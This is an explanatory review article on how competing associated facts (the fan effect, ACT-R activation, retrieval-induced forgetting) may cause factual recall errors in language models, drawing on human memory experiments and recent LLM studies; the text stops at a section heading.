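# Interference among associated facts as a cause of language model errors and manipulability

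## What it means for facts to compete

In psychology, interference is a common failure of memory in which one item becomes harder to retrieve because other items share its cue. People take longer to recognise a fact about a person when they have learned several facts about that person rather than only one. John Anderson first measured this slowdown, called the fan effect, in 1974.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have a similar weakness. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, come to hold many facts. When a model gets a fact wrong, people usually suspect that the training text mentioned it too rarely or not at all. Interference is a different explanation, in which the weights do hold the fact but other facts about the same thing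 make it harder for the model to recall.

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, has a bachelor's degree from Toronto, a master's from British Columbia and a doctorate from Stanford. LLMpedia's *Andrej Karpathy*, an encyclopedia article that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, lists Toronto and Stanford. Another LLMpedia article on Karpathy, written by one of Meta's Llama models, lists Stanford and British Columbia. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. If GPT-5-mini were asked where Karpathy took his master's degree and it answered "Stanford", it may never have learned that he studied at British Columbia, or it may have learned this but Stanford interfered with its recall.

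Cases like this raise two questions. Do language models fail more often on entities they have learned many facts about? And can someone writing a prompt exploit the competition by choosing words that strengthen a wrong association until it overrides a fact the model has learned?

Even a short prompt may be enough to make facts compete. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was never part of an act named the All-Stars. The model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Both recorded for the label, but Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the label is more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text, and that this association overrides the explicit exclusion.

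### Cues, fan and frequency

A *cue* is anything used to retrieve something from memory, such as a word, a name or the question in a prompt. The *fan* of a cue is the number of different facts associated with it. *Frequency* is how often an entity or a fact has appeared in what a person studied or in a model's training text. A thousand web pages that mention Karpathy's time at Tesla raise the frequency of that one fact without increasing the fan of his name.

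A *competitor* is a fact or answer, other than the right one, that the same cue brings up. An *intrusion* is the error of giving a competitor as the answer. In reply to the question about the master's degree, "Stanford" would be an intrusion, while "Oxford" would more likely be a bad guess.

Fan and frequency usually rise together, because people with many known facts also get many mentions, but an experimenter can vary repetition and competition separately. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) does this with short passages about invented things, such as a fabric and a martial art. One version of a passage gives each fact once. A second restates each fact, which raises frequency. A third gives each fact once, then adds a paragraph about a rival entity with its own values for the same attributes, for instance a second fabric made of flax.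 The first and third versions mention each tested fact equally often, so any difference in results between them measures the effect of competition.

Psychologists have a simple formula for what competitors do. Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, state it as a choice rule. The probability of retrieving item E₁ from cue C is

P(E₁ | C) = s(E₁, C) / [s(E₁, C) + s(E₂, C) + … + s(Eₙ, C)]

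where s is how well the cue matches each item in memory. Suppose the right item matches with strength 0.8 and a single competitor with strength 0.2. Retrieval then succeeds 80% of the time. Add three more competitors at 0.2 and success drops to 50%, although the cue matches the right item exactly as well as before. Psychologists call this cue overload. It is also why Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, urged researchers to ask how well a cue singles out its target, and to stop treating a close match as enough.

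### Four kinds of competition

Writing on language models often fails to distinguish four situations that differ in what the cue leaves undetermined. A result about one may not apply to the others.

A relation (the type of link between an entity and a fact, such as birthplace or employer) can have several right answers. Karpathy attended three universities, and most people have had several addresses. The competing facts are all true here, and they cause trouble only when someone asks for a particular one or for a list without repeats. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had two open models name three cities of a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the models raised the scores of all three answers, including any already given, and then in later layers lowered the scores of those already given. Yan and Jia analysed only lists that the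 models got right, so raising the scores of several answers at once is part of ordinary successful recall.

Different relations of one entity can also compete. Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw and her workplace was Paris. Since both are cities, either is a plausible answer to a question about the other, but here each question has only one right answer. A familiar name does seem to bring its associations with it. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal states for real and invented names in otherwise identical prompts. "Curie" adds radioactivity and "Tesla" adds alternating current, while the invented names add only fragments of themselves.

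Facts can also compete when two entities share a name. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing, each of which can mean a company or something else. The models could describe both meanings when the prompt spelled them out. When asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year, they used the right meaning 80% of the time on average. Models tended to favour the meaning with more Wikipedia page views, so this result is evidence about frequency more than about fan.

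Such mix-ups can do damage. A First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because Google's AI summary falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes. MacIsaac, who learned of the summary in December 2025 after the cancellation, told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the details came from articles about another man with the same surname. He sued Google and later ended the suit, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

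Finally, one attribute can have old and new values. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) uses Tiger Woods's age, 45, as its example of a fact. Woods is now 50, and a current model's training text also contains all his earlier ages. The Llama article on Karpathy similarly says he runs AI at Tesla, a job he left in 2022. Tests of factual knowledge often exclude facts that change, so there is less evidence about this kind of competition than about the others.

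### Where a model finds a fact, and how it answers

A language model can get facts from its weights or its prompt. Training puts a *stored fact* in the weights, where it stays the same from one conversation to the next. A user or a search tool can add other facts through the prompt. The MacIsaac error probably came from the prompt, if the summary drew on web articles as he says.

A model's stored knowledge can conflict with the information in its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) reports a case in which the input data gave "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria. The model was supposed to put that data into a sentence, but it wrote a general description of Austria instead. In that case the model relied on its stored knowledge, though a model can also follow the prompt.

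Either way, the answer comes out by the same route. The network reads the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Say three universities have logits of 5, 4 and 3, and everything else scores too low to matter. Their probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. A system that always takes the top token will give the first university every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will give one of the others in about a third of its replies.

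Softmax has the same form as the choice rule for human memory, with exp(z) in place of the match between cue and item. Competitors can therefore greatly reduce the right answer's probability without causing an error, so counting errors can miss interference. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 5 and ten competitors each have a logit of 4, the right answer's probability falls to about 21%. It is still the most likely single answer, so a system that takes the top token gets it right.

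### Why a complete cue should end the competition

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). When only one object fits, the subject and relation form a complete cue. A perfect memory would work like a table with a row for every entity and a column for every relation. Looking up Curie's birthplace would mean reading one cell, however many facts the row held. In the choice rule, every competitor would have a match of zero and the right answer would have a probability of one. So if a model does worse on complete cues as the fan grows, with frequency held constant, its cues are failing to separate the facts.

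The argument does not apply when the cue is incomplete, because even a perfect table would have to guess which Boeing was meant, or for which year to give Woods's age. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that extracts databases of facts from language models, deals with shared names by sending a description of the entity along with its name. In the test by Sedova and colleagues, adding the type of entity ("company Apple") raised the average from 80% to 90.5%, but it reached only 85.1% for the meaning a model did not favour. Interference therefore seems to persist with a fuller cue, although "a person Boeing" is still not a very specific description of William Boeing.

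In a cleaner demonstration, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer networks on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations each, and one random answer for each subject-relation pair. Every cue was complete, and networks that represented each subject with at least 128 numbers learned all the facts perfectly, so a high fan does not make errors inevitable. The required network size does grow in proportion to the number of facts per subject, but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

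Ravfogel and colleagues then made the networks too small, using 24 to 48 numbers per subject. Between 78% and 84% of the resulting errors gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% by chance. At 48 numbers, the probability was split almost evenly between the right answer and the same subject's other answers. These errors are intrusions in the strict sense. They also depend on how a network stores its facts. When the vectors for subjects stayed fixed at random values during training, such errors made up 39% of the total, compared with 84% in ordinary networks of about the same accuracy. These are toy networks, trained on random facts with equal frequency. Whether large models run short of room in the same way is an open question.

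Cues that are complete as written can still have similar representations inside a network because the names in them resemble each other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes training a model on up to a million made-up facts about which country a place is in. New names built from pieces of real place names damaged the model's older knowledge more than random identifiers did, and the choice of answers mattered little. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models generate citations, found that they blend the details of papers with similar titles and authors even when those papers are very highly cited, so frequency does not fully prevent interference. Both studies concern overlap between entities and do not measure the fan of a single entity.

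### What each kind of measurement can reveal

Human experiments often measure reaction times, which can reveal competition even when people make almost no errors. Badham and colleagues trained people on sets of three pictures, two cues and a target, until they knew them well, and then timed their answers. People responded faster to one cue that belonged to a single target than to that cue plus another that belonged to two targets. They were faster still with two cues that each belonged to one target, so the delay did not come from seeing a second cue. The training had also largely ruled out poor learning as the cause. Standard language models have no equivalent of reaction time, because they do about the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens.

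Token probabilities are the nearest substitute. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses them to measure how uncertain a model's recall is. Tong and colleagues measure how much the gap between the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right candidate changes when they blank out one keyword in the question. The gap changed by 0.45 on average in questions the models got wrong and by 0.50 in questions they got right. Strong associations are evidently just as common behind correct answers, and an error depends on whether they outweigh the rest of the question. Probabilities can also mislead, since a low figure for "University of British Columbia" may only mean that the model was about to write "UBC".

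Error rates are closest to what users care about, but they don't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% without written reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because passing one of two encoding tests is easier than answering all four questions correctly. Interference could still account for much of the gap. To find out how much, a researcher would have to check whether the models' wrong answers were competitors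 of the right ones.

Interventions inside a network go further by changing its internal states and measuring the effect. In each of four models, Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, averaged the internal states over all questions that received the same answer, which gives each answer a location. Shifting a wrongly answered question from the wrong answer's location towards the right one's, late in the network, corrected 83–97% of errors, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2–4%. But shifts towards a third, arbitrary answer worked about as well, so a successful correction does not prove that the model held the fact. In the three larger models, 52–60% of wrong answers were to questions that the same model got right as multiple choice, and in those cases the right answer's location was already among the nearest to the model's internal state partway through the network. This is more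 suggestive, because it is the pattern we would expect if a stored fact narrowly lost to a competitor, but it does not show why the competitor won. Attributing that to the fan would require varying the number of facts about an entity during training while keeping frequency constant.

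## Experiments on people: the fan effect and the ACT-R model

In experiments on people, the experimenter can directly control the number of facts by inventing them. In the 1974 experiment that first measured the fan effect, participants memorised 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A doctor is in the bank", "A lawyer is in the church" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. This number is called the fan, so the lawyer had a fan of two and the doctor a fan of one. Participants practised with questions like "Where are the lawyers?" until they could answer them all correctly, as Anderson recounts in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (1983).

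Participants then took a speed test. A sentence appeared on a screen, and they pressed one key if they had studied it and another if they had not. Psychologists call the studied sentences targets and the others foils. The foils recombined people and places from the studied list, so "The doctor is in the park" could be a foil. Every word in a foil was therefore familiar, and participants had to remember which person was paired with which place to answer correctly. The mean times, in seconds, were as follows.

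| Fan of the place | Target, person fan 1 | Target, person fan 2 | Target, person fan 3 | Foil, person fan 1 | Foil, person fan 2 | Foil, person fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 | 1.197 | 1.221 | 1.264 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 | 1.250 | 1.356 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 | 1.262 | 1.471 | 1.465 |

People took about a quarter of a second longer to recognise a target when both its person and its place appeared in three facts than when each appeared in only one. They made few errors, mostly slips that they corrected as soon as they pressed the wrong key. Anderson and a colleague later found the same slowdown with faces assembled from stock eyes, mouths, chins and hair. People took longer to recognise a face if its features also appeared in other faces.

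In the min effect, the smaller of the two fans influences response time more than the larger, so their sum alone does not determine the time. A cue linked to few facts partly makes up for one linked to many. People accepted a target in 1.198 seconds when the person and the place each had two facts, and in 1.188 seconds on average when one had three facts and the other had one. The difference was much larger for foils, at 1.356 seconds against 1.263.

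The average times in the table fit poorly with an obvious explanation of the fan effect, that people go through what they know about the lawyer one fact at a time. In such a serial search, people would find a target about halfway through the list on average but would have to reach the end before rejecting a foil, so each extra fact should add about twice as much time for foils as for targets. In the table, an extra fact about a person adds 62 milliseconds for targets and 52 for foils, and an extra fact about a place adds 39 and 86. The averages are 50 and 69 milliseconds, which are closer to equal than to two to one, although the figures for places alone would fit a serial search.

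Anderson concluded that both cues, the person and the place, act at once. A search that always ran to the end of the list would explain the equal slowdowns, but not the other results. If people searched only from the person, the fan of the place would not matter. If they started from the person on some trials and from the place on others, response time would depend on the sum of the fans and there would be no min effect.

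### Sharing out activation

Anderson's explanation is that reading a word activates the matching concept in memory, and activation then spreads to the facts linked to it. The amount of activation that can spread from a concept is limited, so the more facts it is linked to, the less each one gets. A fact that gets less activation takes longer to retrieve.

ACT-R, a mathematical theory of human cognition that Anderson developed, makes this precise. The activation of fact i is

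Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the fact's base level, meaning how available it is whatever the question. Each j is a cue in the question, Wⱼ is the attention that the person gives to that cue, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between the cue and the fact. That strength depends on how well the cue predicts the fact:

Sⱼᵢ = S + ln P(i | j)

where S is a constant and P(i | j) is the probability that fact i is the one needed, given cue j. If a cue has n facts and all are equally likely, this probability is 1/n and the strength becomes S − ln n. Every doubling of the fan takes 0.69 off the strength of each link. The response time is

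T = I + F exp(−A)

where I covers reading the sentence and pressing the key, and F converts activation into seconds.

In *The Fan Effect: New Results and New Theories* (1999), Anderson and Lynne Reder fitted these equations to the 1974 times with I = 0.845, F = 0.613 and S = 1.45. They set the base level to zero and gave equal attention to the person, the place and the word "in", so each W is one third. The calculation can leave out "in" because it appears in every sentence and so favours none of them.

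When a target's person and place both have a fan of two, each cue has a strength of 1.45 − 0.69 = 0.76. Adding a third of each strength gives an activation of about 0.50. The model then predicts a retrieval time of about 0.371 seconds and a total response time of 1.216 seconds, compared with the 1.198 seconds people took.

For foils, the model assumes that people retrieve the closest fact they can find and notice that it does not match the sentence. They start from the person half the time and from the place the other half. The fact they retrieve shares only one cue with the sentence, so it gets activation from only one source. Suppose the person appears in one fact and the place in three. Starting from the person gives an activation of 1.45/3 = 0.48 and a time of 1.223 seconds. Starting from the place gives (1.45 − 1.10)/3 = 0.12 and a time of 1.390 seconds. The predicted average is 1.307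 seconds, somewhat slower than the 1.263 seconds people took.

Putting all the numbers into the equation for targets leaves a simple formula:

T = 0.845 + 0.233 × (fan of person × fan of place)^(1/3)

The formula multiplies the two fans, which explains the min effect, because 1 × 3 is less than 2 × 2. It also predicts a total slowdown of 252 milliseconds from the smallest fans to the largest, close to the 246 in the data. It is less accurate about the size of the min effect, predicting 34 milliseconds for targets, where the data show about 10, and 14 for foils, where the data show 93. This is still a good fit for 18 conditions with only three fitted numbers, but it supports the general shape of the theory more than its details.

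### Number of facts or share of mentions

In this derivation, the fan matters only because it determines P(i | j). If a person encounters some facts more often than others, the number of facts no longer determines the probability of each one, so an experiment can test which of the two slows people down.

Anderson varied how often participants studied and were tested on each fact. For example, a lawyer might have two facts, each presented three times per block, while a farmer had four facts, one presented three times and the others once each. The farmer's main fact was therefore presented as often as each of the lawyer's facts, and had the same half share of that person's presentations, but it had twice the fan. Fan made little or no difference in this comparison. Frequency had a large effect, as people recognised the farmer's main fact much faster than the other three.

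The equation predicts this because P(i | j) is 1/2 for each of the lawyer's facts and for the farmer's main fact, but 1/6 for each minor fact. Unpublished work from Anderson's laboratory also separated the effect of a fact's share from that of its absolute frequency. People responded more slowly to a fact they had studied four times when they had studied the same concept's other fact eight times rather than twice. The extra study of the other fact lowers the tested fact's share from two thirds to one third without changing its own frequency.

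In ACT-R, the number of distinct facts is therefore only a stand-in for each fact's share. Extra web pages about Karpathy's time at Tesla, for example, would shrink the share of every other fact about him. If language models behave like people in this respect, interference could be worse for a well-known person with one dominant fact than for an equally well-known person with twenty facts of similar frequency, at least on questions about the minor facts.

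Frequency also enters the theory by another route, through the base level:

Bᵢ = ln Σₖ tₖ^(−d)

where tₖ is the time since the kth encounter with the fact and d, usually 0.5, sets how quickly each encounter fades. One encounter 100 seconds ago gives a base level of ln 0.1, or −2.30. Four encounters at about that time give ln 0.4, or −0.92. Mentions of a fact thus help it twice, by raising its base level and by increasing its share of the cue. Mentions of its competitors reduce its share and leave its base level alone. This is why the total number of mentions of an entity is a poor guide to how easily someone will retrieve a particular fact about it.

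In the theory behind ACT-R, the strength of the link between cue j and fact i is the logarithm of how many times more likely the fact becomes once the cue appears, ln [P(i | j) / P(i)]. When all facts are equally likely overall, P(i) is the same for all of them, and the constant S is −ln P(i). With 26 equally likely facts, S would be ln 26, or 3.26. Anderson and Reder's fitted value of 1.45 is much lower, so in practice S is an adjustable parameter.

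Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, point out that the same expression is pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than expected by chance. They also show that some vector models of meaning, which learn a list of numbers for each word from text, approximate this measure. The theory therefore predicts interference between words that people never studied together if their meanings are close.

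Link and colleagues replicated the classic fan effect with Dutch materials in their first experiment. In the second, they used word vectors to build "semantic fans", in which an item's competitors were chosen only by similarity of meaning. People were slower and less accurate on items with larger semantic fans. Counting only the facts explicitly attached to a name may therefore miss some of the competition, since facts about similar things can interfere too.

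### From slow answers to wrong ones

Activation varies from moment to moment, so the fact with the highest average activation does not always win. ACT-R gives the probability of retrieving fact i as

P(i) = exp(Aᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/t)

where the sum runs over all the facts that compete and t measures the noise. This is the same softmax rule that language models use. Suppose the right fact leads every competitor by 0.5 and t is 0.25. It wins 88% of the time against one competitor and 71% of the time against three. A larger fan does further damage by lowering the strength of each link, which reduces the right fact's lead.

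Links between facts can also make people accept something false. Anderson and a colleague had participants learn pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", then say whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. "Touched lawyer" is false, but both words are linked to the doctor. Participants were much slower to reject such combinations, and made more errors on them, than when the two original sentences had nothing in common. The shared doctor did not affect speed or accuracy on true combinations.

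A rival explanation of the fan effect is that people actively suppress competing concepts when they retrieve a fact. On this view, someone who recalls that the lawyer is in the park suppresses "church", the lawyer's other location, which makes "church" harder to recall whatever the cue. ACT-R includes no suppression, so practising "lawyer in the park" weakens "lawyer in the church" only by taking a larger share of the strength of the lawyer's links.

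Anderson and Reder's 1999 experiment tested these explanations against each other. Participants learned facts about people in places, with fans of two and four, and retrieved some of the facts more often than others. They showed the ordinary fan effect, answering more slowly at the larger fan and making errors on 9.2% of targets, up from 6.8% at the smaller fan. They also made errors on 12.3% of the facts that shared a cue with a heavily practised fact, compared with 7.1% of control facts.

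Both explanations predict that result, but they make different predictions about facts such as "The sailor is in the church". No heavily practised fact about the sailor competes with this one, but if suppression occurs, practising facts about the lawyer should have suppressed the church. Anderson and Reder found no evidence that facts of this kind were harder to retrieve, so competition for the cue was enough to explain their data. Their result does not rule out suppression in other tasks. The main evidence for suppression comes from experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting, which use a different procedure.

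### Facts that belong together

Some extra facts cause no interference. Anderson describes an experiment by Smith, Adams and Schorr in which participants learned that Marty produced a sour note and that he realised his seam was split. Learning that Marty also painted an old barn slowed their recognition of the facts, as usual. But when the third fact was that he played damaged bagpipes, which links the other two into a single story, participants recognised the three facts as quickly as two.

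People in the bagpipes condition may have judged only whether the tested fact fitted the story, without retrieving it. Reder and Anderson checked this by changing the foils. Participants learned several facts about a doctor taking a train. When the foils concerned something else, such as putting soap in a washer, people could reject them for not fitting, and the number of train facts made no difference. When the foils also concerned trains, people had to retrieve the exact fact. Their responses became much slower, and a large fan effect returned.

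In a later study, Reder and Ross told participants to judge whether a sentence fitted what they had studied. Participants were then faster when they had studied more facts on the theme. Knowing more related facts can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the wrong answers are so close to the right one that people must recall the exact fact. The choice of wrong answers matters just as much when a language model takes a multiple-choice test.

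Reder and Anderson also gave some participants a second theme about the doctor, such as running. The second theme slowed people down, but the number of facts in it had no effect. They proposed that memory groups facts under themes, so that when someone looks for a train fact, activation from the doctor divides between the train trip and running, regardless of how many running facts there are.

Gabriel Radvansky, a psychologist who studies how people remember events, took the idea of grouping further. In *Mental Models and the Fan Effect*, Radvansky and Zacks (1991) used sentences about objects in places, such as a potted plant in a hotel. People recognised facts about several objects in one place faster than facts about one object in several places, and the facts about one place showed no fan effect. Radvansky and Zacks proposed that people build situation models, mental representations of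 a described scene. Several objects in a hotel fit into one scene, while a plant in three different buildings needs three scenes, which compete with each other.

A slowdown that depends on which cue has the extra facts is called a differential fan effect. In 1993 Radvansky, Spieler and Zacks found one in the opposite direction, using facts about people in places that hold only one person at a time, such as a telephone booth. One person can visit several such places, but several people would not normally be in one together. Extra people per place slowed responses more than extra places per person did.

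Anderson and Reder replied in 1999 that ACT-R can explain such differences through the attention weights W. In the model, retrieval time is proportional to the fan of each cue raised to the power of its weight. At a weight of one third, tripling a cue's fan makes retrieval take 44% longer. At a weight of 0.1 the increase is 12%, and at zero the fan has no effect. People who attend mostly to the object would therefore show a fan effect for objects and little or none for places.

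Radvansky (1999) argued in *The Fan Effect*, a response in the same issue of the journal, that this account fits a broader range of data less well and that the organisation of facts into situation models does influence retrieval. The objection has some merit, because a weight chosen after seeing which fan effect is larger can fit either result, while the situation-model theory predicts which facts people will combine.

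A later experiment at Carnegie Mellon, Anderson's university, tested the weights by manipulating attention. One group studied 28 person-place facts with photographs of the people and answered only questions that started from a person. The other group saw the places laid out on a grid and answered only questions that started from a place. The fan effect was larger for the dimension people focused on. Each extra fact slowed responses by 98 milliseconds on the focused dimension and 63 on the other in the first group, and by 118 and 73 in the second. Situation-model theory predicted a smaller effect for the focused dimension if people organised the facts around it, as they were told to. The result favours ACT-R, although people drilled in questions from one side may not form the scenes they would form unprompted.

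The two theories imply different ways of counting the facts about an entity. If Radvansky is right, ten facts that describe one event might interfere no more than a single fact does, and a researcher who counted each one separately would overestimate the interference.

### What practice changes

Anderson found that familiarity often speeds retrieval. If more knowledge always slowed it, experts would be the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject, a problem he calls the paradox of the expert. In 1975, participants took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a less famous senator. They presumably knew more facts about Kennedy, but they had also encountered his name and the fact that he was a senator far more often, so this comparison does not separate the effect of fan from that of frequency.

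Peter Pirolli and Anderson, who published their study in 1985, separated the two by giving people the same amount of practice at different fans. Participants learned sentences such as "The doctor hates the lawyer". In one condition each word occurred in only one sentence, and in the other each word also occurred in a second sentence. Testing ran five days a week for five weeks, with 24 presentations of each sentence a day, or 600 in all. Response times in both conditions followed a curve of the form

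T = 0.36 + b (P − 0.5)^(−c)

where P is the number of days of practice. The exponent c was the same with and without the extra facts, and so was the limit of 0.36 seconds. The two curves therefore approach each other, and Anderson concluded that the fan effect would disappear with enough practice.

With equal exponents in the equations, the part of the response time above 0.36 seconds remains longer by the same percentage in the fan condition, however much people practise. The gap in milliseconds shrinks because responses in both conditions get faster. In ACT-R, practice raises the base level B, which multiplies the whole retrieval time by a smaller number without changing how activation is divided among the links. Practice must also speed up reading and responding, since the limit of 0.36 seconds is well below the 0.845 seconds that Anderson and Reder allowed for those steps in the 1974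 experiment.

Practice could speed up retrieval without reducing confusion between facts. If it raises the base level of the right fact and its competitors equally, the increase cancels out of the choice rule. People would fail to retrieve a fact less often, but would mix up the facts just as often. In 1983, Anderson instead proposed that a practised concept can send out more activation in total. That would widen the lead of a fact that matches all the cues, reducing both confusion and delay.

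New facts can interfere with even very familiar ones. Lewis and Anderson had participants learn up to four made-up facts about famous people, for example that Napoleon was a singer or came from India. Participants then judged which statements were true either in the real world or in this fantasy world. They recognised real facts much faster than invented ones, but the more fantasies they had learned about a person, the longer they took to confirm real facts such as George Washington crossing the Delaware, even though they knew the fantasies were fiction. The slowdown can be attributed to fan because participants' lifetime exposure to the real facts did not depend on how many fantasies the experimenters assigned.

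### Fans beyond the laboratory

Laboratory experiments typically use fans of one to four, while people know dozens or hundreds of things about a friend or a home town. In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues worked out what the theory predicts for such large fans. They included a retrieval threshold, so that the person guesses if no fact's activation exceeds it. In the noise-free version of the model taught in the ACT-R tutorial, accuracy drops from 100% to the guessing rate of 50% as soon as the fan reaches four.

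Adding noise makes the decline gradual. The probability of correctly accepting a target is then approximately

P(yes) = [exp(a/t) + g exp(τ/t)] / [exp(a/t) + (f − 1) exp(b/t) + exp(τ/t)]

where f is the fan of both cues, a is the activation of the right fact, b is the activation of each fact that matches only one cue, τ is the threshold and g is the chance of guessing "yes". With the strongest associations that Fisher and colleagues tried and the lower of their two thresholds, the formula gives 98% at a fan of three, 65% at ten and 13% at 25. Most of the errors at 25 come from retrieving one of the 24 competitors and concluding that the sentence is false. Response times, meanwhile, stay between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds. At large fans, then, the theory predicts interference that shows up mainly as errors, where the 1974 experiment found it almost entirely in speed.

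At still larger fans, the predicted accuracy falls close to zero before it climbs back to 50%, because S − ln n eventually becomes negative and a cue that matches a fact then lowers that fact's activation. The right fact matches two cues, so its activation falls below that of competitors that match one. The standard ACT-R software prevents this by replacing negative values with zero, but Fisher and colleagues chose to leave out that restriction. Their choice does not affect the decline by a fan of 25, since the strengths are still positive there.

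The model's prediction that people would deny most of what they know about anyone with 25 associated facts is hard to believe. Fisher and colleagues note that people seem to retrieve memories of their own lives effectively despite what may be very large fans. The earlier experiments suggest that this is because people group facts by theme or scene, have met some facts far more often than others, and may need to judge only whether a statement fits what they know. Everyday questions also tend to supply more cues than a person and a place. The model includes none of these factors, so its predictions for large fans apply to a memory full of equally frequent, unrelated facts.

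Those predictions are hard to test on people because study time grows with the square of the fan. A balanced experiment needs at least 2f² pairs for a fan of f. At two seconds per pair and one to three passes through the list, a fan of 25 takes between 0.7 and 2.1 hours of study, and a fan of 100 takes between 11 and 33. Participants also forget early pairs while they study later ones, so they need still more passes. Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for a single session at a fan of 10 to 15. Ravfogel and colleagues exceeded that limit by training small networks on up to 16 facts per subject.

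## Experiments on people: how recalling one fact suppresses others

Fan experiments vary how many facts share a cue. Other experiments keep that number constant and vary which of the facts people recall. Recalling some of them makes the others harder to recall later, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. Psychologists disagree about whether suppression causes it, and John Anderson and Reder found no sign of suppression in their fan experiment.

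### Practising half of a category

*Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced the standard procedure. Its first author, Michael Anderson, is not the John Anderson who developed ACT-R.

Students first studied eight categories of six words each, shown as pairs such as "Fruit Orange" for five seconds a pair. They then practised recalling three words from each of four categories. For each word, they saw a prompt such as "Fruit Or___" three times, at growing intervals, and tried to recall the word. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took a surprise test on everything they had studied.

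If a student practised "orange" but not "banana", then "orange" is a practised item and "banana" is an unpractised related item. Members of categories that the student did not practise are baseline items. If practising "orange" had no effect on "banana", students would recall related and baseline items equally well. Different students practised different words, so each word served equally often in each role. Every category had six studied members, so the fan was constant, and practice changed only how often students had retrieved the competitors.

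In the first experiment, 36 students saw each category name and had 30 seconds to recall its members. They recalled 73.6% of practised items, 48.4% of baseline items and 37.5% of related items. Practice therefore lowered recall of the related items by about 11 percentage points, although students had studied them for as long as the baseline items.

Some of that loss could have happened during the test itself. Students tended to recall the practised words first, and recalling several members of a category makes the remaining ones harder to recall, an effect called output interference. The later experiments controlled the order by testing one word at a time. The cue for each word was the category name plus the word's first two letters in experiment 2, or its first letter in experiment 3.

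All three experiments also compared strong members of a category, which people readily name, with weak ones. For fruit, "orange" is a strong member and "guava" is a weak one. The table shows the percentage of words that students recalled.

| Experiment | Members | Practised | Unpractised related | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | 81.0 | 40.3 | 56.0 |
| 1 | Weak | 66.2 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
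| 2 | Strong | 91.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| 2 | Weak | 79.9 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 3 | Strong | 78.9 | 53.9 | 63.4 |
| 3 | Weak | 64.1 | 45.1 | 38.8 |

Recall of strong related words fell in every experiment, by 15.7, 8.0 and 9.5 percentage points. Recall of weak ones fell by 6.3 points in experiment 1, did not fall in experiment 2, and may have risen in experiment 3. Output interference cannot explain all of this, because when students in experiment 2 had to recall the strong related words before the practised ones, they still recalled only 77.8% of them, compared with 85.4% of baseline words in the same position.

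The choice rule, in which an item's chance of retrieval is its share of the total strength under the cue, has trouble explaining the difference between strong and weak members. Suppose that all six members of a category are equally strong and that practice doubles the strength of three. Each unpractised member's share then falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, whether the members were all strong or all weak to begin with. In experiment 1, however, strong members lost 28% of their baseline recall and weak members only 15%.

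The rule could still hold if weak members also compete with strong ones that were not on the list. A student trying to recall "hickory" as a tree may think of "oak", and a little extra strength for the practised trees would then hardly matter. Experiment 3 tested this with categories of three strong and three weak members, where the competitors outside the list were the same whichever half students practised. Practising the weak members reduced recall of the strong ones by 9.5 points, while practising the strong members did not reduce recall of the weak ones. The forgetting thus depended on the strength of the unpractised word, not the practised one. This suggests that facts that come readily to mind are at greater risk of being suppressed than obscure ones.

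### Three explanations

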